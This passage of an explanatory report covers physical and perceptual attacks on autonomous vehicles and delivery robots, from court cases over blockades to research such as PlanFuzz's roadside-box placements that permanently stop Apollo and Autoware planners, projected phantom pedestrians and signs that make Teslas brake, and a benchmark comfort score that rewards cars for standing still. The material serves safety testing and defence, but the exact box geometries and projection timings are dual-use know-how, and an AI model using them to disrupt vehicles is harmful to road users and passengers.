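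On 27 July 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the first court to weigh the two sides, granted a preliminary injunction barring Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. The court found that the city would probably win its nuisance claim and that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo. City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026) notes that the company could still offer rides at night with cars it had charged during the day.

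The quiet lasted less than three weeks. By 14 August the state's Court of Appeal had suspended the injunction while it considered Waymo's request for a longer suspension, and Waymo could again use the lots all night. The City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026) stresses that the appeal judges acted before hearing the city's arguments and did not overturn the lower court's findings. The judges gave Waymo until 2 September to file its last brief on the suspension and asked both sides to propose a fast timetable for the appeal. As a party to the case, the city has an interest in playing down the setback, but a temporary suspension of this kind is indeed weak evidence of who will win.

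Deterrence theory usually concentrates on the punishment, q × F. The injunction instead targeted G, the gain from blocking the cars. Residents blocked them because they wanted to sleep, and if no cars come at night, they gain nothing by standing in the driveway. A city can therefore sometimes end a blockade by resolving the complaint behind it, without identifying, charging or convicting anyone. This works only if the protesters want something specific that a court or company can give them, such as closing a charging lot at 11 p.m. It would not satisfy people who object to robotaxis themselves.

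### Philadelphia: an arrest that did not discourage

In 2026 Uber brought small wheeled robots to the centre of Philadelphia to carry restaurant meals along the pavement. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of the University of Pennsylvania, stops each one she meets by standing in front of it. She objects to delivery robots altogether and says they are taking jobs from human couriers.

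On 14 October somebody called the police. The officers told Marvin to get out of the robot's way, and when she refused they led her off in handcuffs, according to 凤凰网's *因阻拦Uber配送机器人拒不避让！美国费城一78岁女子被警方逮捕* (2026). She was charged with disorderly conduct and planned to contest the charge, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects her protest.

A robot should stop for a person in its path. Engineers can hope to train it to treat an empty box as harmless, but nobody would want it trained to keep rolling on the assumption that an elderly woman will step aside. The only technical remedy is to steer around her, which she can prevent by stepping sideways, so only the law or persuasion could stop her from blocking the robot.

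Enforcement was quick but failed as a deterrent. The police found Marvin standing beside the robot, had a charge available and cleared the pavement the same day. PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026) reported two days after the arrest that she had told the local press she would do it again. At the end of the month, CNN repeated this in the headline of a long profile by Sottile (2026), *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*.

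Both i and c were as high as they can be, so the failure was that F did not outweigh G. In Pennsylvania, basic disorderly conduct is a minor offence with a fine of at most $300, though carrying on after a warning can make it more serious. G is whatever a committed protester gains from being heard. Marvin had delayed a few meals before her arrest, and afterwards her argument about couriers' jobs appeared in the national news and on a Chinese website. For a protester who wants attention, an arrest can raise G along with q, and a heavier penalty might have brought Marvin a larger audience.

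The charge could fail in court too. Pennsylvania law defines several kinds of disorderly conduct, and one of them requires that the act serve no legitimate purpose of the person who does it. A political protest arguably has such a purpose. But the First Amendment does not give protesters a general right to block a public way, and police can usually order them to move. Whatever the court decides about Marvin, calling the police can free a delivery company's robot but may not protect its robots from later incidents.

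### San Francisco: a prosecution once something broke

The Denver prosecutors insisted on damage, and in San Francisco damage led to serious charges. In August 2025 the district attorney there charged a 45-year-old man over four incidents with Waymo cars (San Francisco District Attorney, *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES*, 2025). According to the court documents, on 4 July he dived on to a car's bonnet and put a cone over the sensors on its roof. On 29 July he damaged two more cars within half an hour, including the tyres of one and the top sensor of the other. On 11 August he stamped on the windscreen of a car with a passenger inside until it caved in.

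Three of the four counts are for vandalism that caused more than $400 of damage. The fourth is for damage below $400 by someone with earlier vandalism convictions. The announcement does not match counts to incidents, but the cone incident is the most likely basis for the fourth, because it is the only one with no damage described. Even if so, the man had also thrown himself on to the bonnet, so the case does not establish that gently setting a cone on a car is a crime.

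The charges are evidence that prosecutors will act against people who attack robotaxis, but poor evidence that prosecution deters attacks. Prosecutors allege that the man committed these acts while on release in other felony cases, one of which also involved a damaged Waymo. If that is right, an earlier prosecution for the same kind of act had not deterred him. The district attorney's office asked the court to keep him in custody until trial, which would protect the cars from him alone, even if the threat of custody would not have deterred him.

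Safe Street Rebel, the group that put cones on dozens of robotaxis in 2023, stayed well clear of such charges by leaving the cars intact and checking that they were empty. Checking may matter as much as avoiding damage, because California's penal code makes it a misdemeanour to maliciously obstruct the free movement of "any person" on a street, and an empty robotaxi carries no one. A separate rule in the state's vehicle code forbids tampering with a vehicle without the owner's consent. It fits a cone on the bonnet better, but a defence lawyer could argue that placing an object anyone can lift off is not tampering. The activists' doubts about whether coning was legal were therefore reasonable. Lawmakers wrote both provisions with human drivers in mind, who can be obstructed and can remove a cone themselves.

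No legal action clearly ended coning. The protests continued after the state's vote in August 2023, and any later decline would be weak evidence of deterrence, because there were soon fewer cars to target. That August, the DMV made Cruise halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. In October, it suspended the company's driverless permits after another car dragged a pedestrian along the road. Cruise had the larger fleet, so within three months of the vote the DMV had removed most of the cars that protesters could target, for reasons unrelated to coning.

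The group also had a different grievance from the Santa Monica residents. It objected to companies using the city as a testing ground. Manissa Maharawal, a researcher at American University who has studied protests against San Francisco's technology companies, told NPR, in the story that KQED republished, that such trials go ahead "with very little input from anyone who lives here". Cruise answered that the protests hurt residents. It told Fortune (2023) that its cars gave free rides to people who worked late and had few other ways home, and had delivered more than two million meals to people short of food. It also said that deliberately obstructing the cars risked causing traffic jams. The congestion argument is harder for the protesters to answer, because a robotaxi stuck in a lane delays buses and cyclists as well as its owner.

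Police do not always act, even when they are present and the behaviour is plainly dangerous. ABC7's *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* describes a video in which young people jump on to stalled Waymos and somersault off them. An officer moves the crowd aside so that a car can drive on. San Francisco's police had not confirmed any arrests or citations. One officer facing a crowd was probably right to get the traffic moving first, but this left q close to zero for everyone in the crowd.

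A company can sue over more serious acts. According to The Independent, Waymo has sued a driver who, it alleges, ran a stop sign, sped up to hit one of its cars from behind and then rammed it again when it tried to pull over. A lawsuit doesn't need a district attorney's approval, but the company must be able to identify the defendant and show a loss large enough to justify suing. The alleged ramming meets both conditions, while an egged car may not, since cleaning it costs perhaps $67.

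### An object with nobody beside it

In every case so far, the person was in view of the robot's cameras when it stopped. But someone who leaves a box or a plank in the road may be gone an hour before a robot arrives, so the recording shows only the object. A fleet that often uses the same street may have filmed the person earlier by chance, but staff would have to search footage from many cars to find out, just to investigate one short delay.

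Even if police learned who left an object, that might not be enough for a conviction. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person meant to obstruct traffic, and the object itself is no evidence of that, because people also lose boxes from vans and leave planks outside building sites without thinking of robots. For objects left behind, i is therefore low, and c and v are probably low too.

The number of people involved also affects how well enforcement works. Suppose the police have a 5% chance of identifying the person behind any single incident. A man who blocks 30 cars then has a 79% chance of being identified at least once (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79). If 30 people block one car each, each faces only a 5% risk, and the police can expect to identify one or two of them. Enforcement therefore works best against someone like the man in Denver, who keeps coming back in the same car, and worst against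 a trick that spreads by video and that many people try once.

Lawmakers could make it an offence to deliberately obstruct a driverless vehicle, even if it is empty and nothing is damaged. Such a law would close the gap that prosecutors saw in Denver and remove the doubt about empty cars in California. It would have to exempt people who get in a vehicle's way by accident, and it would face the same free-speech arguments as the charge in Philadelphia. It would not help police identify who abandoned a box. If only one culprit in a hundred is punished, a fine has to exceed $5,000 to outweigh a gain of $50, and few courts would impose that for leaving cardboard by the road.

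## Cardboard boxes beside the road that freeze a planner

In 2022 Wan and colleagues found that cardboard boxes beside a clear lane could stop the planners of two open-source driving systems, even when the planner had the exact position of every box. The systems were Apollo, from the Chinese robotaxi company Baidu, and Autoware, which the US Department of Transportation had adopted for its own automated vehicles. Because both systems' source code is public, Wan and colleagues could identify the lines responsible, whereas outsiders could only suspect the planner when cones trapped a Waymo car.

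### Which objects the attacker may use

The attacker in this study may only add common things to the scene, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or other cars, and these must follow traffic rules and leave the car's intended path free. Boxes and bicycles stay outside the lanes the car plans to use, pedestrians stay off the road, and other cars keep to their own lanes. A box in the middle of the lane would not count as an attack, since stopping for it is correct, and neither would the ring of cones in Denver.

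Within these limits, an attack counts as semantic denial of service if it turns a normal driving decision into one so cautious that the car fails to complete its trip or completes it much less well. Emergency and permanent stops both count. The word "semantic" separates these failures from ordinary software faults, because the program keeps running and produces a bad driving decision rather than crashing or hanging.

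Rubbish bins left out on collection day could have the same effect as an attacker's boxes. Qi Alfred Chen, one of Wan's co-authors, said in Route Fifty's *Roadside objects can trick driverless cars* that vehicles cannot distinguish objects left by accident from those left on purpose.

### How two boxes close an open lane

Apollo's planner checks, at each point along the lane, whether the car fits between the objects on either side. Measure sideways positions in metres from the middle of the lane, with the left side negative. Let L and R be the positions of the lane lines, l the inner edge of an object on the left, and r the inner edge of an object on the right. Apollo 5.0 adds a fixed safety buffer of 0.4 m to each object and calculates

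free width = min(R, r − 0.4) − max(L, l + 0.4)

If the result is less than 2.11 m, the default width of the car, the planner treats the lane as blocked.

Take a lane 2.7 m wide, the minimum that Wan and colleagues give for urban roads, with a box 5 cm outside each line. The lines are at −1.35 and 1.35, and the inner edges of the boxes are at −1.40 and 1.40, so the real gap is 2.8 m. The planner calculates

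min(1.35, 1.00) − max(−1.35, −1.00) = 2.00

which is 11 cm too little. In reality the car would pass with about 34 cm to spare on each side. If the road has only one lane, the car stops and stays there for as long as the boxes do.

The rule is also inconsistent. Without the boxes, the free width is 2.7 m and the car drives on with only about 30 cm between its side and each line. Yet the planner requires 40 cm of clearance from a box beyond the line, even though the box is further away than the line.

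Objects outside the lines can close a lane only if it is narrower than 2.91 m (2.11 + 2 × 0.4), so the flaw in Apollo affects only narrow roads. Autoware's buffer is 1.2 m, three times Apollo's. Wan and colleagues calculate that boxes can stop Autoware on a single-lane road up to 4.35 m wide, and even highway lanes are usually no wider than 3.6 m.

A better camera or an extra lidar would not help in either case, because the planner already has the correct measurements.

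### Searching for such flaws automatically

Wan and colleagues found these flaws with PlanFuzz, a tool they built for developers of driving software. It uses fuzzing, a standard method of testing programs by running them on many automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing is usually used to find inputs that crash a program, but a needless stop doesn't crash the driving software, so PlanFuzz must also identify which stops are needless.

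For this it uses a "planning invariant", a rule stating when the planner must not give up. The rule for following a lane says roughly that the car must not stop if

- every stationary object is outside the lane,
- every pedestrian is off the road and not heading for it, and
- every other vehicle is either following behind or keeping to another lane.

Wan and colleagues wrote such rules for eight situations, including lane changes, intersections and parking. They based the rules on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. If the car stops while all the conditions hold, PlanFuzz reports a flaw.

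The generated objects must therefore meet the conditions. PlanFuzz places objects at random, which often breaks the conditions, and then moves any offending object to the nearest permitted position. If it later shifts a box into the lane, it moves the box across to the far side. This keeps the search varied, because always pushing the box back would produce many near-identical arrangements along one line.

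Most arrangements do not stop the car, and knowing only whether it stopped does not help in choosing what to try next. PlanFuzz therefore measures how close the code came to deciding to stop. With boxes 30 cm outside each line of the 2.7 m lane, Apollo's rule gives a free width of 2.5 m, 39 cm more than the car needs. With boxes 20 cm outside, the surplus is 19 cm. The car drives on in both cases, but PlanFuzz keeps the arrangement with the smaller surplus and varies it, gradually approaching one that stops the car.

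PlanFuzz also gives the planner the true position and size of every object, so perception errors cannot cause a stop. This matters because harmless-looking roadside objects can mislead perception too. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun and Wang (2024) moved common objects around within the official guidelines for streets and made Apollo misjudge things like the colour of a traffic light. Apollo then broke 15 of the 24 traffic laws they tested.

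### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues ran PlanFuzz on the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware. They found nine flaws, seven of them shared by both versions of Apollo. Eight can keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of those by stopping it permanently. The ninth causes an emergency stop.

| System | Situation | The planner's mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
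| Apollo | Following a lane | Adds a fixed 0.4 m buffer to objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | Counts a car behind it as occupying the lane it wants to enter | Lane change abandoned |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Takes an object in front of that vehicle as a sign of a traffic queue | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Merges separate objects into one that seems to block its view | Permanent stop |
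| Apollo | Traffic lights | Counts a person standing off the road as being in its path | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | Counts a person walking away from the crossing as approaching | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Stop sign | Counts parked bicycles as traffic waiting its turn | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Adds a 1.2 m buffer to stationary objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
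| Autoware | Following a lane | Adds the same buffer to cars in neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop |

One flaw, the merging of separate objects, looks like a programming mistake because the code does not reset its measurements between objects. The other eight come from rules or settings that someone chose for safety.

The stop-sign flaw comes from a sensible rule. Drivers at a four-way stop go in order of arrival, so Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that came first and waits for each to leave. The list includes any bicycle within 5 m of a lane, even one parked off the road that will never leave. Apollo has a time limit for long waits, but it applies only when a single vehicle or bicycle remains on the list.

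Wan and colleagues checked each flaw by hand and found no false positives. Every reported stop therefore broke one of their rules, but the rules involve some judgement. It is hard to know whether a person standing at a crossing is about to step out, and a company might reasonably want its cars to wait a little, though waiting for ever is much harder to defend. The count of seven permanent stops is also slightly too high, because a person walking away from a crossing soon leaves, and holding the car there would take a succession of walkers or small moving robots.

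PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. It took about 4.5 times as long without the distance measure and about 3.6 times as long without the step that keeps objects lawful, though it still found all nine flaws. An ordinary fuzzer found none of them in 24 hours. The 46-second average is somewhat favorable to PlanFuzz, because the comparison used only driving scenes in which it had already found a flaw.

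### From the planner to a whole car

Because a flaw in the planner might disappear when the rest of the software is running, Wan and colleagues tested three of the nine flaws in a simulator with the complete system, including perception and control. Autoware began to brake when it detected two boxes well outside its lane, stopped about 10 m short of them and was still there half an hour later. Apollo waited at an empty intersection because of two parked bicycles. In the lane-change test, Apollo stayed in its lane because a car was following closely behind, and it missed its turn.

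They also tested Autoware's buffer with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ with a lidar. They marked out a lane 3.5 m wide in a car park and set up a cardboard box and a rubbish bin as obstacles. A person drove for safety, and Autoware processed the recorded sensor data. It detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. The test confirms that real measurements trigger the rule. But Autoware never controlled the car, so only the simulation shows the full sequence from detection to permanent stop.

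These results don't show that a Waymo or a Tesla would stop for boxes beside the road. PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, which robotaxi companies do not publish, although they could run a similar tool themselves. PlanFuzz also cannot prove that a planner has no flaws left. It finds individual arrangements that stop the car, so a developer still has to work out the full range of positions that would stop it.

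### Why a smaller buffer is not a complete fix

Reducing the buffer from 0.4 m to 0.2 m would leave 2.4 m free in the 2.7 m lane, and the car would drive on. But Wan and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned the existing values for safety. The buffer has to absorb errors in both the measured position of an object and the car's steering. If each can be off by 15 cm, the combined error can reach 30 cm, which is too much for a 20 cm buffer.

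Wan and colleagues suggest making the buffer depend on speed, because a slow car needs less room. Apollo could keep 0.4 m at 50 km/h and accept 0.2 m at walking pace, which would let it creep past the boxes as a human driver would. Slowing down also makes any collision less severe, so stopping is worthwhile only when danger is more likely. But the right buffer also depends on the size of the vehicle and the state of the road, and they leave the design to future work.

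They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements, such as a pair of objects placed just outside both lines. This could alert the company, but the car would still need permission to drive through. A remote agent could give that permission, as long as the software does not then reject the agent's path under the same 0.4 m check.

The flaws that involve other road users are harder to fix because the planner has to infer their intentions. Shortening the distance at the stop sign would exclude many parked bicycles, but might also exclude a cyclist waiting close to the kerb. It would be better to check whether anyone is sitting on the bicycle.

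### Later tests of Apollo

Wan and colleagues confirmed that all seven Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. It is unclear whether Baidu has repaired them since. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the closest later evidence in *SafePlanner*. They tested the planner of Apollo 7.0 and counted "immobility" as a failure, along with collisions and uncompleted missions. They do not report any repair of the 2022 flaws, and they did not repeat the earlier tests, since their scenes contained one other vehicle and no boxes or parked bicycles.

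The 20,635 test cases produced 520 hazardous behaviours, which were traced to 15 causes. Five of these causes lead only to immobility, and they account for 156 of the 520 behaviours.

One of the 15 closely resembles the fixed buffer. Before Apollo plans a lane change, it checks that the centers of the two lanes are close enough together. For lanes 3.5 m wide, the limit was 3.8 m, a tolerance of 0.3 m. On the test map the distance was 3.88 m, 8 cm over the limit, so Apollo never planned the lane change its route required, and the car stopped.

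In another case, the car stopped at a stop sign and never moved again. Apollo stops at a sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, and only its stop-sign routine can remove the wall. If the car had to calculate a new route when its front was already over the line, Apollo switched to its ordinary lane-following routine and the wall stayed. Kim and colleagues patched this flaw, the lane-change flaw and two others, which eliminated the failures with no apparent side effects.

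The same planner could also brake too little. In one test, the car hit a stationary vehicle that it had reliably detected from about 20 m away, although full braking would have stopped it in about 6.5 m. The step that smooths the car's motion for comfort had prevented full braking. Making Apollo less cautious overall would therefore be a poor fix, because the excess caution and the insufficient braking come from different parts of the code.

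Finding the part responsible for a failure takes time, and some newer tools automate it. Wan's doctoral dissertation, *Automatic discovery and diagnosis of security and safety defects in autonomous driving* (2025), adds a tool that traces a failure to its cause and saves more than 98.5% of the manual work. *FixDrive* (2025) automates the repair by generating small programs that adjust Apollo's driving strategy. With these programs, Apollo completed some scenarios in which it had previously got stuck. Apollo drove faster only when no vehicles or pedestrians were near.

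*Decictor* (2024) tests for milder forms of the problem. It changes the behaviour of other road users in ways that should not affect the best path, then checks whether the car chooses a worse one. This could catch a needless detour, which a test for permanent stops would miss.

### Planners that learn to drive

In 2022, Wan and colleagues described learned planners as experimental. Tesla and Waymo have since trained their driving software end to end, so a faulty rule may no longer be a line of code that someone can find and change. A learned planner could still pick up an equivalent fault from its training data.

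Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested seven learned driving models in a simulator. Some scenes contained objects that should not affect driving, such as a cone in the next lane or people standing on the pavement. They compared each scene with a matching one on the same stretch of road, and looked most closely at the four strongest models. Most drove on normally, but two slowed by about 10%. One of these, PlanT 2.0, also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where cones stand in the roadworks it had trained on.

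PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object from the simulator, as the planners did in Wan's study, so the swerve was again a planning error. It also made the opposite mistake. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. When vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road, even the strongest models often failed to stop.

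In these tests, learned planners were more prone to driving into things than to stopping needlessly. But the scenes were designed by hand, and a search like PlanFuzz's might find rare arrangements that freeze such a planner. Wan and colleagues suggest guiding that search with the neural network's gradient, which indicates how a small change in the input would shift the output. The gradient could replace their distance measure, which relies on code branches that a neural network doesn't have.

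Developers of learned planners also have to balance caution against progress. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes software that corrects the paths a learned planner proposes, partly by favouring those that make progress along the route. On 36 simulated routes, the full version completed 22 and had 10 collisions. Without the preference for progress, collisions fell to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes. The numbers are small, so they give only a rough idea of the trade-off.

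How a benchmark scores slow driving can influence which of these versions a developer prefers. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), an older scoring system for the CARLA simulator multiplies a car's score by 0.7 each time it drives too slowly, so three violations reduce a perfect 100 to about 34. Most recent studies use the scoring rules of a newer benchmark, Bench2Drive, which reports speed separately and doesn't count it in the main score.

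Bench2Drive's comfort score rewarded cars for standing still. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that it judged each second of a drive separately, and a stationary car passes every second. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent stationary. The two models with the highest comfort scores stood still for almost half the time and had the lowest driving scores. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues do not separate needless caution from other reasons for being stuck. Their correction scores comfort over the distance driven, which reduces the correlation to 0.06, so a car that freezes in front of two boxes no longer raises its comfort score by waiting.

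## Flat pictures taken for people, and a painted wall taken for road

PlanFuzz gave each planner the true position of every object. On the street, the perception software has to estimate those positions, and a flat picture can mislead it. The robot may stop unnecessarily because it mistakes a picture of a person for a real person, or fail to detect a wall because it mistakes a picture of a road on the wall for a real road.

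### Why one image does not settle distance

In a simple camera, an object's height in the image depends on both its size and its distance:

image height = focal length × object height ÷ distance

The focal length, measured here in pixels, describes how strongly the lens magnifies. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall at 20 m spans 1,000 × 1.7 ÷ 20 = 85 pixels. Halving both the size and the distance leaves the image unchanged, so a picture of the same person, 0.85 m tall and 10 m away, also spans 1,000 × 0.85 ÷ 10 = 85 pixels.

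The same ambiguity can arise without an attacker. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of printed advertisements as decoys, includes a photograph of a Tesla's display on which the moon appears as a yellow traffic light. The moon is about 3,470 km across and 384,000 km away, so it would span 9 pixels in the camera above, the same as a traffic-light lamp 30 cm across at 33 m.

Software with only one image needs further clues. It can use an assumed height of about 1.7 m for people, but then it places the half-sized picture at 20 m, twice its true distance. It can also use the point where an object meets the road. If the camera is 1.4 m above a flat road, feet at 20 m appear 1,000 × 1.4 ÷ 20 = 70 pixels below the horizon, and feet at 10 m appear 140 pixels below it. This test exposes the half-sized picture if it stands on the road, but fails for a picture on a billboard or the back of a bus, where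 the feet are above the road.

Neural networks that estimate distance from single images learn such clues from examples. The clues work well on ordinary streets because people there are rarely half the usual size.

### What a second view adds

Two cameras mounted side by side record the same object at slightly different places in their images. The difference is

shift = focal length × spacing ÷ distance

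This formula does not include the object's size, so the software can calculate the distance without knowing what the object is. With cameras 0.3 m apart, the person at 20 m shifts by 15 pixels and the picture at 10 m shifts by 30.

A single camera can get a second view by moving. Suppose the car drives 5 m forward. The person is now 15 m away and spans 113 pixels, while the picture is 5 m away and spans 170. The car can measure how far it has driven, so it can calculate both distances from how much each image has grown. This assumes that the object stands still, since a pedestrian's image also grows faster if they walk towards the car.

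Lidar needs no second view, and a picture on the surface does not change its measurement.

| | Real person, 20 m away | Half-sized picture, 10 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Height in one image | 85 pixels | 85 pixels |
| Shift between two cameras 0.3 m apart | 15 pixels | 30 pixels |
| Height after the car drives 5 m forward | 113 pixels | 170 pixels |
| Time for a lidar pulse to return | 133 nanoseconds | 67 nanoseconds |

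The two-camera method gets less accurate with distance. At 100 m the shift is only 3 pixels, and an error of one pixel either way could put the object anywhere from 75 to 150 m away. Movement gives the least information around the point the car is heading for, which is the part of the image that matters most, because that point stays still while everything else spreads outwards from it.

The same measurements can expose a painted landscape. In a real view, the nearby road shifts a lot between two cameras and distant hills hardly shift at all. If someone prints that view on a wall 20 m away, the road and the hills all shift by the same 15 pixels. The painted scenery also grows too quickly in the image as the car approaches. A car doing 40 mph (64 km/h) covers about 18 m in a second, so a wall 50 m ahead becomes 1.56 times as large in that time, while a real hill a kilometre away grows by less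 than 2%. A camera-only car therefore receives enough information to detect a painted wall, though its software may not use it.

### People and signs made of light

The best-known experiments with flat pictures come from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns drivers of hazards and reads signs to them. An ADAS, or advanced driver-assistance system, helps a human driver but does not replace one.

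Researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the surface of a closed road and let a Tesla approach it with its cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car identified the picture as a pedestrian and automatically braked to 14 mph. On a fast road, a sudden slowdown could cause a rear-end collision.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither can have detected a body there. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, treating what the camera detects as real even if no other sensor confirms it. The low stopping threshold described earlier leads to such a policy. A missing radar echo was weak evidence that the road was clear anyway, because radar also misses real objects. Lidar could have provided stronger evidence, because its pulses would have passed through the place where the person seemed to stand and reflected off the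 road behind. A planner can more safely weigh such a measurement of empty space against the camera's detection.

The geometry of the camera image alone also offered a clue that the figure was not a real person. A figure projected onto a flat road from 10 to 13 m ahead of a camera 1.4 m high would fill the same part of the image as an upright figure only 32 cm tall. A real adult's head would appear above the horizon, which nothing lying on a flat road can do. If the projection was roughly like this, the Tesla's detector responded to the outline of a person without checking whether the size was plausible.

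The researchers then tested how briefly a road sign could appear and still be recognised by the car. They projected stop signs onto a screen 2 m in front of it for one to 24 frames, at 24 frames a second. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. On a closed campus road, they inserted a stop sign for half a second into an advertisement playing on a television, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. Their project page reports the same reaction to a sign that lasted only 125 milliseconds, which a human driver could easily miss.

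A car could defeat these brief signs by ignoring anything that appears for less than half a second, with little risk of missing a real stop sign, which stays in view for several seconds. The same rule would be dangerous for pedestrians, because a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in half a second. In Tempe, Uber's one-second "action suppression" delayed a test car's response before it hit and killed a pedestrian.

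In the first version of the study, *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), projected lane markings made the Tesla steer into the lane for oncoming traffic.

Both manufacturers dismissed the findings, according to *Phantom Menace*, an article by the training company DeepLearning.AI. Mobileye replied that its system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". That answer is reasonable for a device that only notifies a driver, but not for a car that brakes on its own. Tesla declined to comment on a car whose owner had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature. Tesla's objection weakens the stop-sign result, because ordinary customers did not have that feature, but it does not affect the projected-pedestrian result.

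Tesla has since replaced the computers and cameras that were tested and removed radar from its cars, so the experiments are weak evidence of how a current Tesla would react. They remain useful because they show that a car with several kinds of sensor can still brake for something only one of them detects.

### A detector for projections

Nassi and colleagues also proposed a defence that needs only the camera. When the ordinary software detects a sign, four small neural networks each examine one aspect of it:

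- The context network gets the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through the sign.
- The light network checks the brightness, because a projection gives off more light than a painted sign reflects.
- The depth network gets the movement of the image between frames, from which it can infer the shape of the scene.

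A fifth network combines their outputs into a single decision. Splitting the checks among networks makes the detector harder to fool, because a projection that looks right in one respect will often look wrong in another. For example, a stop sign projected onto a smooth wall may pass the surface check but still look out of place, because stop signs are not usually found on walls.

In tests, the detector caught 99.4% of the projected signs without rejecting any real ones. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. An early version with three networks also caught 97.6%, but it mistook 2% of real objects for projections, according to *Phantom Menace*. The drop in false rejections matters more than the 1.8-percentage-point gain in detection, because real signs vastly outnumber projected ones. A car that passed 500 real signs a day would have ignored about ten of them with the early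 version.

Zero errors on 5,108 test images does not mean the true error rate is zero. Even if all the images had shown real signs, a perfect score would be statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about one in 1,700, or two missed signs a week for the same car. The test was also fairly easy, because the real signs came from night drives in a city, the projections came from only nine surfaces, and the researchers drew the training and test images from the same recordings.

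The detector handles signs, and extending it to people would make its errors more dangerous. A car that wrongly dismissed a stop sign might run through a junction, but it would drive at a person if it made the same mistake with a pedestrian. Depth would help more with people than with signs, though, because a real person, unlike a real sign, is not as flat as a projection.

### Pictures that work in daylight

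Unlike a projection, a print doesn't wash out in sunlight or require a projector, which costs a few hundred dollars. *bAdvertisement* shows a widely used detector marking the people in a billboard advertisement as pedestrians, although nobody had designed the advertisement to deceive it. The study also found that the Mobileye 630 PRO did not use a sign's colour or surroundings to identify it, so it could register a sign hidden in an advertisement on a bus as real.

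A robotaxi passes advertisements showing people every day, including some on the sides of buses, and it could hardly drive down a shopping street if it braked for all of them. Accurate distance measurements solve most of the problem because they place the "person" on the surface of the bus, though the car still has to keep clear of the bus itself.

More recent work uses anamorphic pictures, distorted drawings that look solid from one viewpoint, like pavement art that seems to open a hole in the ground. *PHANTOM* (2025) tested such pictures in the CARLA driving simulator at 20 to 50 mph. In sunny and cloudy conditions they fooled the camera-based detectors in every trial, but only when the car was 7 to 8 m away, because the illusion depends on the viewpoint.

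At 50 mph a car covers 8 m in about a third of a second and cannot stop within that distance. The likely harm is that it brakes hard for no reason with traffic behind it. A planner that used data from the previous second could flag the detection as suspect, since a sizeable solid object does not suddenly appear 8 m ahead on an open road. But a child can run out from between parked cars, so the planner would also have to check whether there was anywhere the object could have come from. These results come from simulation. On a real street, printing, dirt and worn asphalt could all weaken the effect.

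### Mark Rober's wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer and popular YouTuber, tested the opposite error. His crew put a foam wall across a road and covered it with a picture of the road, the sky and the surroundings. A Lexus with a Luminar lidar stopped in front of it. A Tesla Model Y on Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, drove through it at about 40 mph (George 2025, *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall*).

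The video had 10 million views in two days, and viewers soon accused Rober of faking it. Hawkins goes through the accusations in *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird*. The most serious was that Autopilot had not been on. Rober then released unedited footage showing Autopilot on a few seconds before the crash.

The same footage shows Autopilot switching off a fraction of a second before the impact. Some of Tesla's defenders attributed this to Rober's hands on the steering wheel. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* points instead to an NHTSA investigation of Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles, where Autopilot had on average given up control less than a second before the impact. Whatever the cause, the car was already too close to the wall to stop. At 40 mph, a car needs about 20 m to stop on a dry road even with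 full braking, and it covers only 18 m in a second. Autopilot and the car's separate emergency braking system should both have been braking already, but neither reacted.

Other criticisms concern how the video was made. Autopilot came on at 39 mph in the published version and at 42 mph in the unedited footage, so Rober had filmed more than one run. The hole in the wall had a cartoonish outline, evidently because someone had cut it in advance. Luminar promoted the video on its website for a time, though Rober said the company had not paid him. These are good reasons to treat the video as entertainment that includes a test, but none of them explains why the car did not brake. Viewers also cannot work out a failure rate from one filmed crash, because they do not know how many runs Rober made.

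Brad Templeton (2025), who advised Google's early self-driving car project, objected that Rober had tested the wrong system. A reader of his blog protested that vast numbers of older Teslas were still on the road. Templeton answered that nobody should expect Autopilot to cope with such a wall, and that the video should have compared it with the current state of the art. The reader is right that the result is relevant to people who own such cars, and Templeton is right that it is poor evidence about what cameras can do with better software.

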